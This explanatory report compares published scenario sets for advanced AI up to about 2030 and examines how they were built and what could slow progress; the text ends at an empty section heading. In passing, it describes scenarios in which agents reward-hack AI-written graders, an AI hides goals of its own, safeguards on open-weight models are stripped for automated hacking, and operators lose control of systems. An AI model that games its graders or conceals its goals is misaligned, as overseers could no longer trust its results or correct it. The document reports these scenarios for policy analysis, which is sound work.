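# Five scenarios for advanced AI: plateau, take-off, market consolidation, US–China arms race and international diplomacy

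## What are AI scenarios, and who has written them?

An AI scenario is a coherent account of one way artificial intelligence could develop. Its writers state their assumptions and work out what would follow, without claiming that it will happen. They usually write several contrasting scenarios to cover the main uncertainties, such as how fast AI improves and who controls it. Since 2023, governments, international organisations and research institutes have published several such sets, most looking ahead to about 2030. They wrote them mainly for officials, who must decide on laws and budgets before anyone knows how capable AI will become.

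### Scenarios, forecasts and plans

A scenario describes what would follow if certain things were true. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, includes a Plateau scenario in which developers run out of good data on the internet, larger models stop being much better than smaller ones, and investors lose interest. The think tank then works out the consequences, for instance that Europe gains ground by building on freely available models. Readers can learn from this reasoning even if the data never run out.

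A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how likely it is, and it can be checked against events. Daniel Kokotajlo and three co-authors made one in April 2025, when they published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals or exceeds people at almost all cognitive tasks. If 2027 passes without AGI, that will count only somewhat against their forecast, because even the most likely year may have a fairly low probability.

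A plan, by contrast, sets out what somebody intends to do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025. In these documents, developers describe how they will manage risks as their models become more capable. A company or a ministry can test its plan against several scenarios, and use forecasts to help decide which of them deserve the most attention. The report uses scenarios and forecasts together to discuss AI up to 2030.

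### Where scenario planning came from

Herman Kahn and his associates at RAND, an American defence research institute, began to use scenarios for planning in the 1950s. According to Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. In the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn defined a scenario as a "hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". Two corporate planners, Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Royal Dutch Shell, then brought the method into business, but they used "scenario" to mean a state of the world at some future date, regardless of the steps that led there. AI scenarios include both kinds, as some tell a story period by period and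 others mostly describe the world of 2030.

Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail at turning points, when a company most needs them. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was 2.1% growth for the following year, but the economy shrank by 1.8%. Shell tried scenarios experimentally in 1971 and recommended them throughout the group in 1973. They did not work at first, because managers could not act on scenarios that merely combined the obvious uncertainties. Wack concluded that a useful set must also separate what is still open from what past events have already settled. For example, once heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, a flood downstream will follow within days. Similarly, in the Plateau scenario, the largest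 models keep growing until mid-2026, even as money becomes scarce, because companies had already begun building the data centres.

According to Wack, the method prepared Shell's management for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. *Ghost in a Shell (2021)*, a history that draws on the company's scenario archive, is more skeptical and treats the scenarios' later fame as partly myth. It also presents them as a means by which Shell tried to persuade its own managers, Western governments and the public that large oil companies had a lasting role. AI scenarios may also be meant to persuade, since the people who write them often have policies to recommend.

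The method is most appealing when people cannot agree on how likely different futures are. Practitioners cited by Millett found that teams could agree on which futures were plausible but rarely on how probable each was. AI is such a case, since the experts consulted for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress.

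### The vocabulary

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions. What a model has learned is encoded in a large set of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts little by little as the model works through data. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. The AI Futures Project estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and its successor, GPT-4, took 2 × 10²⁵, almost 70 times as much. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the training compute of frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. *Inference compute* is the computing power used to run a model once it has been trained.

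An *agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human guidance. Given a goal, it makes a plan and acts on it using tools and other software. The Centre for Future Generations gives Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, as one example.

*Automated AI R&D* is the use of AI systems to do much of the research and engineering that produces better AI. The AI Futures Project measures its effect with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it, including the time experiments take to run. The multiplier covers only progress from better algorithms, meaning better ways of turning computing power into performance. The project estimates that these account for about half of all AI progress, and that the rest comes from using more computing power.

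An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, also called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A hospital or a small company can adapt such a model to its own needs and keep its data in-house. But if the developer discovers a danger after release, it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. This is difficult because developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, as they would with ordinary software. A company can train a model to follow a list of principles, but the AI Futures Project thinks the company can only check whether the training worked by watching how the model behaves.

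### The five scenarios of the Centre for Future Generations

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published in July, describes the think tank's five scenarios. In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits and ends up with useful but narrow applications. In Big AI, a few American companies deploy capable agents, which still need human oversight, and come to control the market. In the third scenario, the United States and China race for military advantage through AI, and in the fourth, states agree to limit the technology. In the last, take-off, AI systems improve themselves and their capabilities rise very fast.

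The five scenarios differ in the speed of progress and the concentration of development. Progress is fast if automated research drives rapid growth towards fully autonomous, general-purpose agents, and gradual if it levels off and narrower systems take over. Concentration ranges from a single dominant actor to many competing ones. Özcan and colleagues warn that they have not defined these dimensions precisely and that each scenario's position is approximate. They worked from a longer list of factors to develop the scenarios; two axes with two ends each would yield only four combinations.

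Each scenario has two endings, which can differ as much as the scenarios do. Plateau leads up to one last, enormous training run in 2027. In the ending called "A bright winter", the new model is only modestly better, AI shares collapse, and people spend the next two years learning to make good use of the AI they have. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds and the plateau ends. Within months another company releases an open-weight model of similar strength, a research group removes its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Both endings of Big AI concern power. In one, tireless digital workers bring growth but harm workers and compromise ethics. In the other, a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them.

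### The other sets

An early example is *Five Worlds of AI*, a 2023 blog post by the theoretical computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak. It borrows its format from a 1995 paper in which Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on the answers to open questions in computational complexity. In AI-Fizzle, progress in AI stalls. In Futurama and AI-Dystopia, AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, which benefits most people in Futurama but only a tiny elite in AI-Dystopia. In Singularia and Paperclipalypse, AI becomes something like a superior alien species, benevolent in Singularia and fatal to humanity in Paperclipalypse. Impagliazzo's worlds are mutually exclusive because each corresponds to a mathematical conjecture, but Aaronson and Barak point out that theirs could mix and that humanity could move from one to another.

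The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, has produced two sets. It developed the five scenarios in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* in 2023 but published them only in April 2025, when there were already newer models to consider. *AI Scenarios 2030* replaced that report in June 2026 and sorts five new scenarios by whether progress slows, continues or takes off. Progress slows in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but in Open Frontier open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones, and both the economic benefits and the misuse spread much further. Progress continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, which differ mainly in whether people stay involved in most work or lose it. Progress takes off in only one scenario, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 and has concealed goals of its own. All five leave out any action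 by the British government so that officials can test policies against them.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published four trajectories for AI in February 2026: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues, who wrote them, describe each largely by what AI can do in 2030. If progress slows, AI systems handle well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days. If it continues, they perform many digital professional tasks that would take a person a month. Each trajectory has two variations, which include AI that remains poor at learning from experience and, at the most advanced, superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI-Driven Productivity Scenarios* (Samson, Kalash and Zivkovic, 2025), written for the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors, sets out four other scenarios: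 flat AI, US-led AI, multipolar AI and AGI.

*AI 2027* is a different kind of scenario, a single detailed storyline. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month and then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Most scenario writers say they are not making predictions, but the AI Futures Project states that its goal is "predictive accuracy". The scenario's authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their median estimates, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, were somewhat later. Kokotajlo had written an earlier storyline in 2021, covering the years 2022 to 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page.

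*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the dispute over such storylines. Supporters value the detail because it makes critics name the step they find implausible. Sceptics reply that a story can be implausible even when each of its steps is plausible. Arithmetic supports the sceptics if the story is read as a forecast, since ten independent steps that each have a 90% chance will all come true only about 35% of the time. This objection matters much less to a reader who wants to know how one development could lead to another.

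| Authors | Set | Published | Horizon | Scenarios | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson and Barak | *Five Worlds of AI* | 2023 | Open | 5 | None |
| Government Office for Science | *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* | April 2025 (written 2023) | 2030 | 5 | None |
| AI Futures Project | *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Late 2020s | 1, with 2 endings | 2027 as the most likely year for AGI |
| Özcan and colleagues | *Advanced AI* | July 2025 | About 2029 | 5, with 2 endings each | None |
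| Hobbs and colleagues | *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* | February 2026 | 2030 | 4, with 2 variations each | None |
| Government Office for Science | *AI Scenarios 2030* | June 2026 | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | 5 | None |

These groups did not work independently, so agreement between their scenarios is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The Centre for Future Generations sought informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, and Daan Juijn, one of the Centre's authors, is among the people the AI Futures Project thanks for reviewing *AI 2027*. Hobbs and colleagues took advice from Yoshua Bengio and from the writing team of the *International AI Safety Report*, which then used the OECD's work.

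Every set with several scenarios has one in which AI disappoints and one in which it reaches or passes human ability across the board. The sets differ more on politics. The OECD's trajectories cover capability but not companies or states, and the British set of 2026 treats the arms race as one feature of Take-Off. Only the Centre for Future Generations has separate scenarios for a US–China race and an international agreement. The sets also differ in how little progress they allow for. In the OECD's slowest trajectory, which rests on information up to October 2025, AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was that autumn. Eight months later, the Government Office for Science set even the bottom of its capability scale at systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026.

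## How are the scenarios built from their assumptions?

Writing a set of scenarios means choosing the factors that matter, ruling out combinations of them that make no sense, and deciding which of the remaining combinations to develop. The Centre for Future Generations has documented these choices for its five scenarios closely enough that a reader can redo much of the work. Redoing it shows that the published rules remove a little over half of the possible combinations, and that nearly all the other choices were matters of judgement.

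### Nine yes-or-no parameters

The Centre started from 25 candidate parameters, 22 of which appear in its published tables. A factor qualified only if it could change a major decision, for example by redirecting billions in AI investment. To make the parameters as causally independent of each other as possible, the team set aside "upstream" factors, which matter mostly through their effect on something else, and "downstream" factors, which mostly follow from something else. It excluded a public backlash against AI as upstream because a backlash would work mainly by stopping the growth of models or making an international agreement more likely. It excluded mass unemployment as downstream because unemployment depends on how autonomous AI systems become. Nine parameters remained, each of which either comes true or does not.

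| Parameter | Threshold for "yes" |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | Agents reliably plan and carry out well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI R&D | Agents can speed up the whole of AI R&D at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them for it |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent misuse that would cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in damage or a change of over 3% in election results |
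| Scalable alignment | Developers know a method that reliably gives AI their own goals, even where people can no longer judge its work accurately |
| Narrow US lead over China | The leading American developer is less than one year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least one year ahead of all its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download the weights of at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP |
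| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects, such as investments of over $10 billion or nationalisations, to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI |
| Multilateral AI safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt binding limits on developing models above some threshold |

(A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others.)

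Readers can check later whether an exact threshold has been met, but a threshold doesn't capture differences of degree. In Big AI, agents make AI research 50% faster, yet under the Centre's definition this counts as no automated AI R&D. The threshold for open-weight models will also become outdated as algorithms improve. A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP in 2029 should be considerably more capable, and more useful to a criminal, than one trained with the same amount in 2025.

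The nine answers also don't explain how the world got into the state they describe. The Centre drew the causes from factors it had earlier set aside as upstream. A shortage of good training data holds back progress in Plateau, and an invasion of Taiwan disrupts the supply of chips in one ending of Arms Race.

### 512 combinations and four rules

Morphological analysis means listing every combination of the chosen factors and then removing the inconsistent ones. Here, nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. FoAM's *Scenario methods*, which reproduces a literature review's list of eight types of scenario technique, puts morphological analysis under "dimensions of uncertainty". The Centre chose the method because it can handle more than two dimensions. The team worked with pairs and triplets of parameters, so it did not have to read through 512 descriptions. Nine parameters form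 only 36 pairs, and ruling out one combination of answers for a pair removes 128 of the 512 combinations.

The Centre describes four combinations that it ruled out:

- *No automated AI R&D and no scalable alignment.* Without automated research, AI is less likely to become so capable that misalignment is very dangerous, so the Centre considered alignment a less critical concern here.
- *An escalating US–China rivalry without automated AI R&D.* The Centre thinks AI would probably not become a national security priority without the rapid gains from automated research, which is an assumption about politics and not a point of logic.
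- *Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse.* The Centre left this out "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios.
- *A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, without a multilateral agreement.* If an American company is a year ahead of everybody, it is also a year ahead of China.

The rule on open-weight models contains a slip. The Centre's text excludes open models *without* misuse, but the parameter values printed beside it, "powerful open-weight models = 1, guardrails against misuse = 0", describe the case *with* misuse. The text must be right, since the Plateau ending "Decentralised mayhem" depicts open models being misused. Even so, the guardrails parameter only loosely matches the rule, because it covers closed models and biological design tools but not open models.

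The rules affect separate groups of parameters, so the total is the product of the number of allowed combinations in each group. Of the eight combinations of automated R&D, alignment and rivalry, the rules allow five: all four with automated R&D, and the one without it in which alignment is solved and rivalry does not escalate. The rules exclude one of the eight combinations of front-runner, US lead and agreement, leaving seven. They also exclude one of the four combinations of open weights and guardrails, whichever version of the rule is used, leaving three. No rule affects useful agents, which can go either way. The total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

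Only the rule about the front-runner comes close to being a matter of logic. On its own it would leave 448 combinations, and the other three rules remove a further 238 that the Centre found implausible or less useful. But the front-runner rule also excludes a possible future, unless there is a multilateral agreement. In this future, a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone, so the leading American developer is "less than one year ahead" of China. The Government Office for Science takes this possibility more seriously. Its outlook to 2040 for Slow Burn suggests that slower progress could make China more likely to overtake the United States.

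As another side effect, the rules raise the share of combinations with automated AI R&D from half to 80% (168 of the 210 that remain). This increase comes partly from a decision to drop slow futures in which alignment is unsolved, so it doesn't show that fast progress is likely. Scalable alignment is also solved in all 42 remaining combinations without automated R&D. This is odd, because the AI systems in the Plateau storyline keep cheating the software that grades them. Presumably the Centre meant that alignment does not matter much in such futures, but could not record that in a yes-or-no format.

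The 210 remaining combinations also include 84 strange ones, in which AI can triple the speed of AI research but cannot reliably do a five-step office task. One more rule would remove them and leave 126. Morphological analysis lists every combination of the chosen parameters, but the parameters may be the wrong ones, and some combinations left on the list may not make sense. Its main advantage is that outsiders can find such gaps, which they could not do if the scenarios had just been written as five stories.

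### From 210 combinations to five scenarios

The Centre then picked out states of the world that it thought the set must include, and asked whether changing the other parameters would alter what a policymaker should conclude. One such state was a dangerous contest between the United States and China, with automated AI R&D, a narrow American lead and no treaty. If escalating rivalry is added as a condition, 12 of the 210 combinations fit this description. They differ in whether alignment is solved, whether agents are useful in ordinary jobs, and what happens with open models and guardrails. The Centre folded variations into other scenarios if it thought they did not change the basic story, although solving alignment would seem to make a great difference to how a race ends. It admits that some finer distinctions were lost.

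The aim was to write no more than ten narratives, so as not to overwhelm readers, and the final number was ten. Narratives that began in the same way were given a shared opening, up to the event where they diverge. This seems to be how ten narratives became five scenarios with two endings each.

A group of 20 experts from academia, civil society and government commented on the drafts, mostly in the autumn of 2024. The Centre excluded people who worked directly for industry, to avoid commercial influence. The first draft of Arms Race assumed that state-backed competition would lead to acute conflict, but some experts thought a long, tense stand-off was also possible, so the scenario now has an ending for each. After DeepSeek and other Chinese developers released strong open-weight models, the Centre rewrote an ending of Take-off to include more countries and companies. This revision came too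 late to be discussed in the structured expert sessions.

The finished stories therefore follow the original combinations only loosely. In "The agent economy", one ending of the Big AI scenario, people can use open agents as an alternative to the American companies. These agents are slightly weaker than the best closed ones, and no mass misuse follows. This is close to the kind of future the rule on open-weight models was supposed to exclude.

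Another team with the same 210 combinations could well have chosen a different five. Some methods make the selection more mechanical. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025), which deals with interacting global crises, uses cross-impact balance analysis. Experts judge how the parts of a system affect one another, and the method combines a very large number of these judgements mathematically to find the states the whole system is most likely to end up in. Two teams using the same judgements would get the same result. They could still disagree about every judgement, and a calculation that favours likely states might discard an unlikely but catastrophic one that a government ought to prepare for.

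### How the Centre attached numbers

The Centre gives numbers for the largest training run completed each year and the degree to which AI can automate AI research. It derived these numbers largely from the finished stories, so they illustrate the scenarios but are not independent evidence for them.

The baseline for training compute is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, the estimated figure for xAI's Grok 3. Compute initially grows by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 a year, depending on the scenario. The Centre expects this growth to slow as companies run short of electricity, chips and data, and as communication between more and more chips causes delays. It therefore gives each scenario a damping rate of 0.7 to 0.9, but its text doesn't include a formula for applying it. The table below assumes that the growth factor is multiplied by the damping rate each year. In Take-off, for example, compute grows 3.5-fold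 in 2025, 3.5 × 0.9 = 3.15-fold in 2026, and so on.

| Scenario | Growth in 2025 | Damping | 2025 | 2027 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5× | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Big AI | 3× | 0.8 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 12 |
| Diplomacy | 3.25× | 0.85 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 33 |
| Arms Race | 3.25× | 0.875 | 1.5 | 11 | 44 |
| Take-off | 3.5× | 0.9 | 1.6 | 14 | 84 |

*Largest training run completed in the year, in units of 10²⁷ FLOP, before adjustments for events in particular endings.*

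On this reading, the largest runs in Take-off reach about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2029, about 66 times as much as in Plateau, where they peak at about 2.5 × 10²⁷ in 2027 and then shrink. Most of the gap comes from damping. If compute kept growing at its initial rate, Take-off would be only about five times ahead. This matters because the Centre chose the damping rates to suit its stories, while the growth rates can be compared with the 3.4-fold annual growth that the AI Futures Project expects for the leading company.

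The assumed formula matches the storylines poorly. In the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau, the largest public models use well over 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, which fits. But the last great training run, launched in early 2027, uses five times more compute than any public model before it, or over 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the peak in the table. In Big AI, the leading companies expect to pass 10²⁸ by the end of 2027, against 6.4 × 10²⁷ in the table. In Take-off, the flagship models of summer 2028 have used more than 10²⁹. Even without damping, the Centre's growth rate would give only about 7 × 10²⁸ for that year. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the Take-off figure is a total budget that includes many rounds of further training after the first. The Plateau figures in the table do, however, start to fall in 2028, when nobody trains a new large model in "A bright winter".

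None of these growth rates is extreme by recent standards. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* that training compute is growing about fourfold a year, faster than even Take-off at its start. The Centre took its upper bound from that analysis, which found that training runs of up to 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, if trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time of writing. Under the assumed formula, Take-off reaches about 380 times the compute of Grok 3 by 2030. Take-off is therefore fast mainly because of what AI systems do with the computing power. The Centre warns that compute and capability need not rise together. The compute figures also give little early indication of which scenario the world is in, because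 the highest figure for 2025 is only 1.4 times the lowest.

The Centre bases its projections for the automation of AI research on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A score of 0 represents the starting solution that each participant receives, and 1 represents a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. The Centre adds 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the slower scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in the faster ones, until scores approach 1.7, where it expects the test to stop being informative. However, it puts Take-off at 1.21 for the end of 2025, the same as the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus, which would take a jump of 0.46 in one year rather than 0.2 to 0.25. It also does not say which score corresponds to a threefold speed-up of AI R&D, the threshold at which a scenario counts as having automated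 research.

### How the British government and the OECD built theirs

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) also used morphological analysis, on a smaller scale. In 2023 the office chose five critical uncertainties: capability; ownership, constraints and access; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitics. It gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 2⁵ = 32 possible scenarios. Testing each outcome against every other left 13 combinations, and experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

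A vote leaves a clearer record than a discussion, and choosing 5 from 13 leaves out far fewer options than choosing 5 from 210. But the voters were looking for contrast, so their choice isn't evidence of which futures are likely. The office had also decided to exclude any largely benign scenario, because most of the experts it spoke to thought a good outcome would require government action, and the scenarios could not include any action by the British government. It consulted over 70 people but worked quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and it acknowledged that it might have missed some evidence and perspectives.

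For its 2026 set, the Government Office for Science separated labour displacement from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs. It then scored each of the six resulting uncertainties from 1 to 5. For example, Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 3 for distribution and model access, while Open Frontier scores 5. Scores capture more detail than yes-or-no answers, but six five-point scales have 15,625 possible combinations, far too many to discuss. The office describes the method as unchanged, but in explaining the update it describes research, workshops and peer review and mentions no new round of elimination. As a result, the set omits some futures. The office concedes that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used, even though laws, costs or habits could keep very capable systems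 out of most workplaces.

The office leaves British policy out of its scenarios, so a new measure is easier to test with them than with the Centre's stories, in which governments already take action. In "Decentralised mayhem", for example, the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers, so an EU official who wants to test a new cybersecurity policy must first decide how much of that to remove. But the Centre can show how governments react to each other, which is essential for a scenario about an international treaty.

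For the OECD, Hobbs and colleagues varied a single factor, the speed of progress, which gave them their four trajectories. Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, the first two authors, had also contributed to the Centre's scenarios. The team reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and mapped the forces behind progress. It then described each trajectory with the OECD's capability indicators, which rate AI from 1 to 5 in nine areas, including language, creativity, social interaction and robotic intelligence. The team created variations by changing some of these ratings. For example, "Forgetful AI" and "Digital Only AI" are both versions of the trajectory in which progress continues.

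Unlike the other approaches, the four trajectories cover every possibility short of AI getting worse, because progress must stall, slow, continue or accelerate. But they cover only the pace of progress. The ratings also make it easier to compare the trajectories with later AI systems than a story would, although experts still have to agree on what counts as a 3 for creativity.

Hobbs and colleagues used trend extrapolation only to supplement this work and make the trajectories more concrete. They report that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people, has doubled every seven months. At that pace, AI would go from one-hour tasks to tasks of about 380 hours, or more than two months of full-time work, within five years. But the result depends heavily on the period used to measure the trend. The Government Office for Science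 cites METR measurements that rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling roughly every three months. Had the seven-month trend held, the February 2026 figure would have been about 40 minutes.

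## What would make AI progress slow or stall?

The rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete depends on larger training runs, trial-and-error training on problems with checkable answers, better algorithms and a great deal of money. Progress would probably slow if one of these failed, but it would stall only if several failed at once. In Özcan and colleagues' Plateau scenario, good data runs out, agents learn to cheat, businesses take years to adopt AI, and investors lose patience.

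### Diminishing returns and the data wall

Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as developers increase its parameters, training data and training compute. Error is usually measured by the loss, which reflects how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Roughly, L = E + a·C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is the training compute, E is the part of the loss that more compute can't remove, and a and α are constants estimated by experiment. If α is 0.05, about the value in early work on language models, using ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the loss by only 11%, and using a hundred times cuts it by 21%.

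The law therefore implies diminishing returns even if it holds perfectly. Developers have overcome them by multiplying compute, and each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about a hundred times as much as the last, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Progress could slow because nobody can pay for the next hundredfold increase, or because slightly better text prediction no longer makes a model noticeably more useful. The law could also stop holding, since it is a pattern in past data.

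OpenAI did experience something like a plateau in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company has published the loss of its successive models after this stage, and the commentator Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models still improved greatly in that time, mostly because OpenAI trained them to reason step by step. On a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o scored 42% and GPT-5 scored 99.6%. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on little text. If the figures are right, one of the main sources of progress contributed little for years without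 causing a general plateau.

The data wall is a related problem. Hobbs and colleagues report that the data used to train frontier models grows 2.6-fold a year, faster than people add text to the web. In Plateau, companies try to fill the gap with synthetic data, which AI generates, but find it expensive and ineffective. Hobbs and colleagues, however, expect datasets to keep growing until 2030. Developers can turn to video and audio, and generate unlimited problems in fields where a computer can check the answers.

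### Agents that fool their graders

Training on such problems uses reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program called a verifier grades the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kind of reasoning that earned good grades. This works well if the verifier can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, for instance by running code. In Plateau, every new field needs its own verifier, so companies have coding agents write them. The models then learn to get good grades without mastering the task, which researchers call reward hacking, and the verifiers written by AI are the easiest to trick. Scores go up, but the agents still lose track of long, untidy jobs.

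If this mechanism is at work, AI should improve fastest where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in its measurements was concentrated in programming and mathematics. In November 2026, METR tested models on less tidy work (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). One task was to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

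These results show a weakness at one point in time, though, so they don't establish a plateau, which is a lack of improvement over time. Ease of checking also doesn't fully explain which tasks AI does well. Code is usually easier to check than most office work, but in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report on its own researchers' use of agents, the agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running models, compared with 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs.

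### Power, chips and investors

Training compute has more than quadrupled each year, while chips deliver only about 30% more computation per dollar each year. Companies have made up the difference by spending more. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.8-fold a year. If investors froze budgets, compute could grow only as fast as chips improved, and a hundredfold increase would take more than 17 years instead of just over three.

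Better algorithms would partly offset a funding freeze. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, equivalent to having 2.8 times as much compute each year. With actual compute also growing fourfold a year, effective compute grows about 11-fold. If budgets were frozen, it would still grow about 3.7-fold a year, roughly half the pace on a logarithmic scale. A funding freeze alone would slow AI without stopping it, unless developers also need ever larger experiments to find better algorithms. Researchers disagree about whether they do.

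Electricity could limit AI progress even if investment continues. Hobbs and colleagues use estimates that the largest training run of 2030 might draw 6 gigawatts, compared with about 20 for all American data centres at the time of the estimate. They expect power to start restricting growth around 2030, and chips and data to do so at about the same time or slightly later. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, but it was already warning of slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia would need far more power than the local grids can support.

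There is no sign yet of the investment drought that Özcan and colleagues imagined for late 2026. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. That month, Fortune put the 2026 capital spending plans of all but Oracle at up to about $740 billion. Hobbs and colleagues had cited a projection of $736 billion for the five biggest spenders for 2025 and 2026 combined.

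These commitments make a sudden stop less likely because some are leases of up to 30 years. But the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more running and expanding their businesses than they take in. To continue, they must draw on savings or raise money, so they depend more on investors' confidence than when profits covered their spending.

### What a slow future might look like

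In Plateau, companies stop training larger models by late 2026 because they hit the data wall and lack money. They turn to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and capable models soon run on phones and laptops. American and Chinese officials stop believing that AI will give either side a decisive military edge. In "A bright winter", start-ups close or become consultancies after the last big training run disappoints. Investors return cautiously in 2028, much as they did after the dot-com crash.

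In "Decentralised mayhem", where that run succeeds, the maker of a rival open-weight model withholds the software that turns it into an agent and adds safeguards meant to withstand tampering. Volunteers quickly write replacement software, and the safeguards last only until December 2027. Ransomware attacks overwhelm shops, logistics networks and local governments. The United States, the EU and China all ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and small firms pay the makers of closed models for protection. This ending is mainly about a pause in progress that leaves governments unprepared for when progress resumes.

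In two of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows only after 2028. In Slow Burn, the causes are scarce computing power, the limits of current model designs and a lack of data for specialised work. In Open Frontier, the cause is a geopolitical conflict that disrupts the supply of chips. By 2030, AI reaches about the same level in both scenarios. It writes nearly all code and handles well-defined tasks as well as a competent human assistant, but people still have to step in occasionally.

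AI is equally capable in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but the consequences are very different. In Slow Burn, companies give AI little autonomy, most job losses affect junior staff, and cyber defences generally keep up with attackers. In Open Frontier, which has strong open-weight models, companies lay off some middle managers as well as junior staff, criminals automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and operators sometimes lose control of their systems. A government that knew progress had slowed would therefore still know little about how much disruption to expect.

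Hobbs and colleagues compare their two slower trajectories to past technologies. Their example for "progress stalls" is passenger aircraft, which became much faster between 1930 and 1960 but then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises sharply near the sound barrier. Their example for "progress slows" is antibiotics, which researchers discovered rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s and more slowly once they had found the easy ones.

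### Time horizons and the OECD's extrapolation

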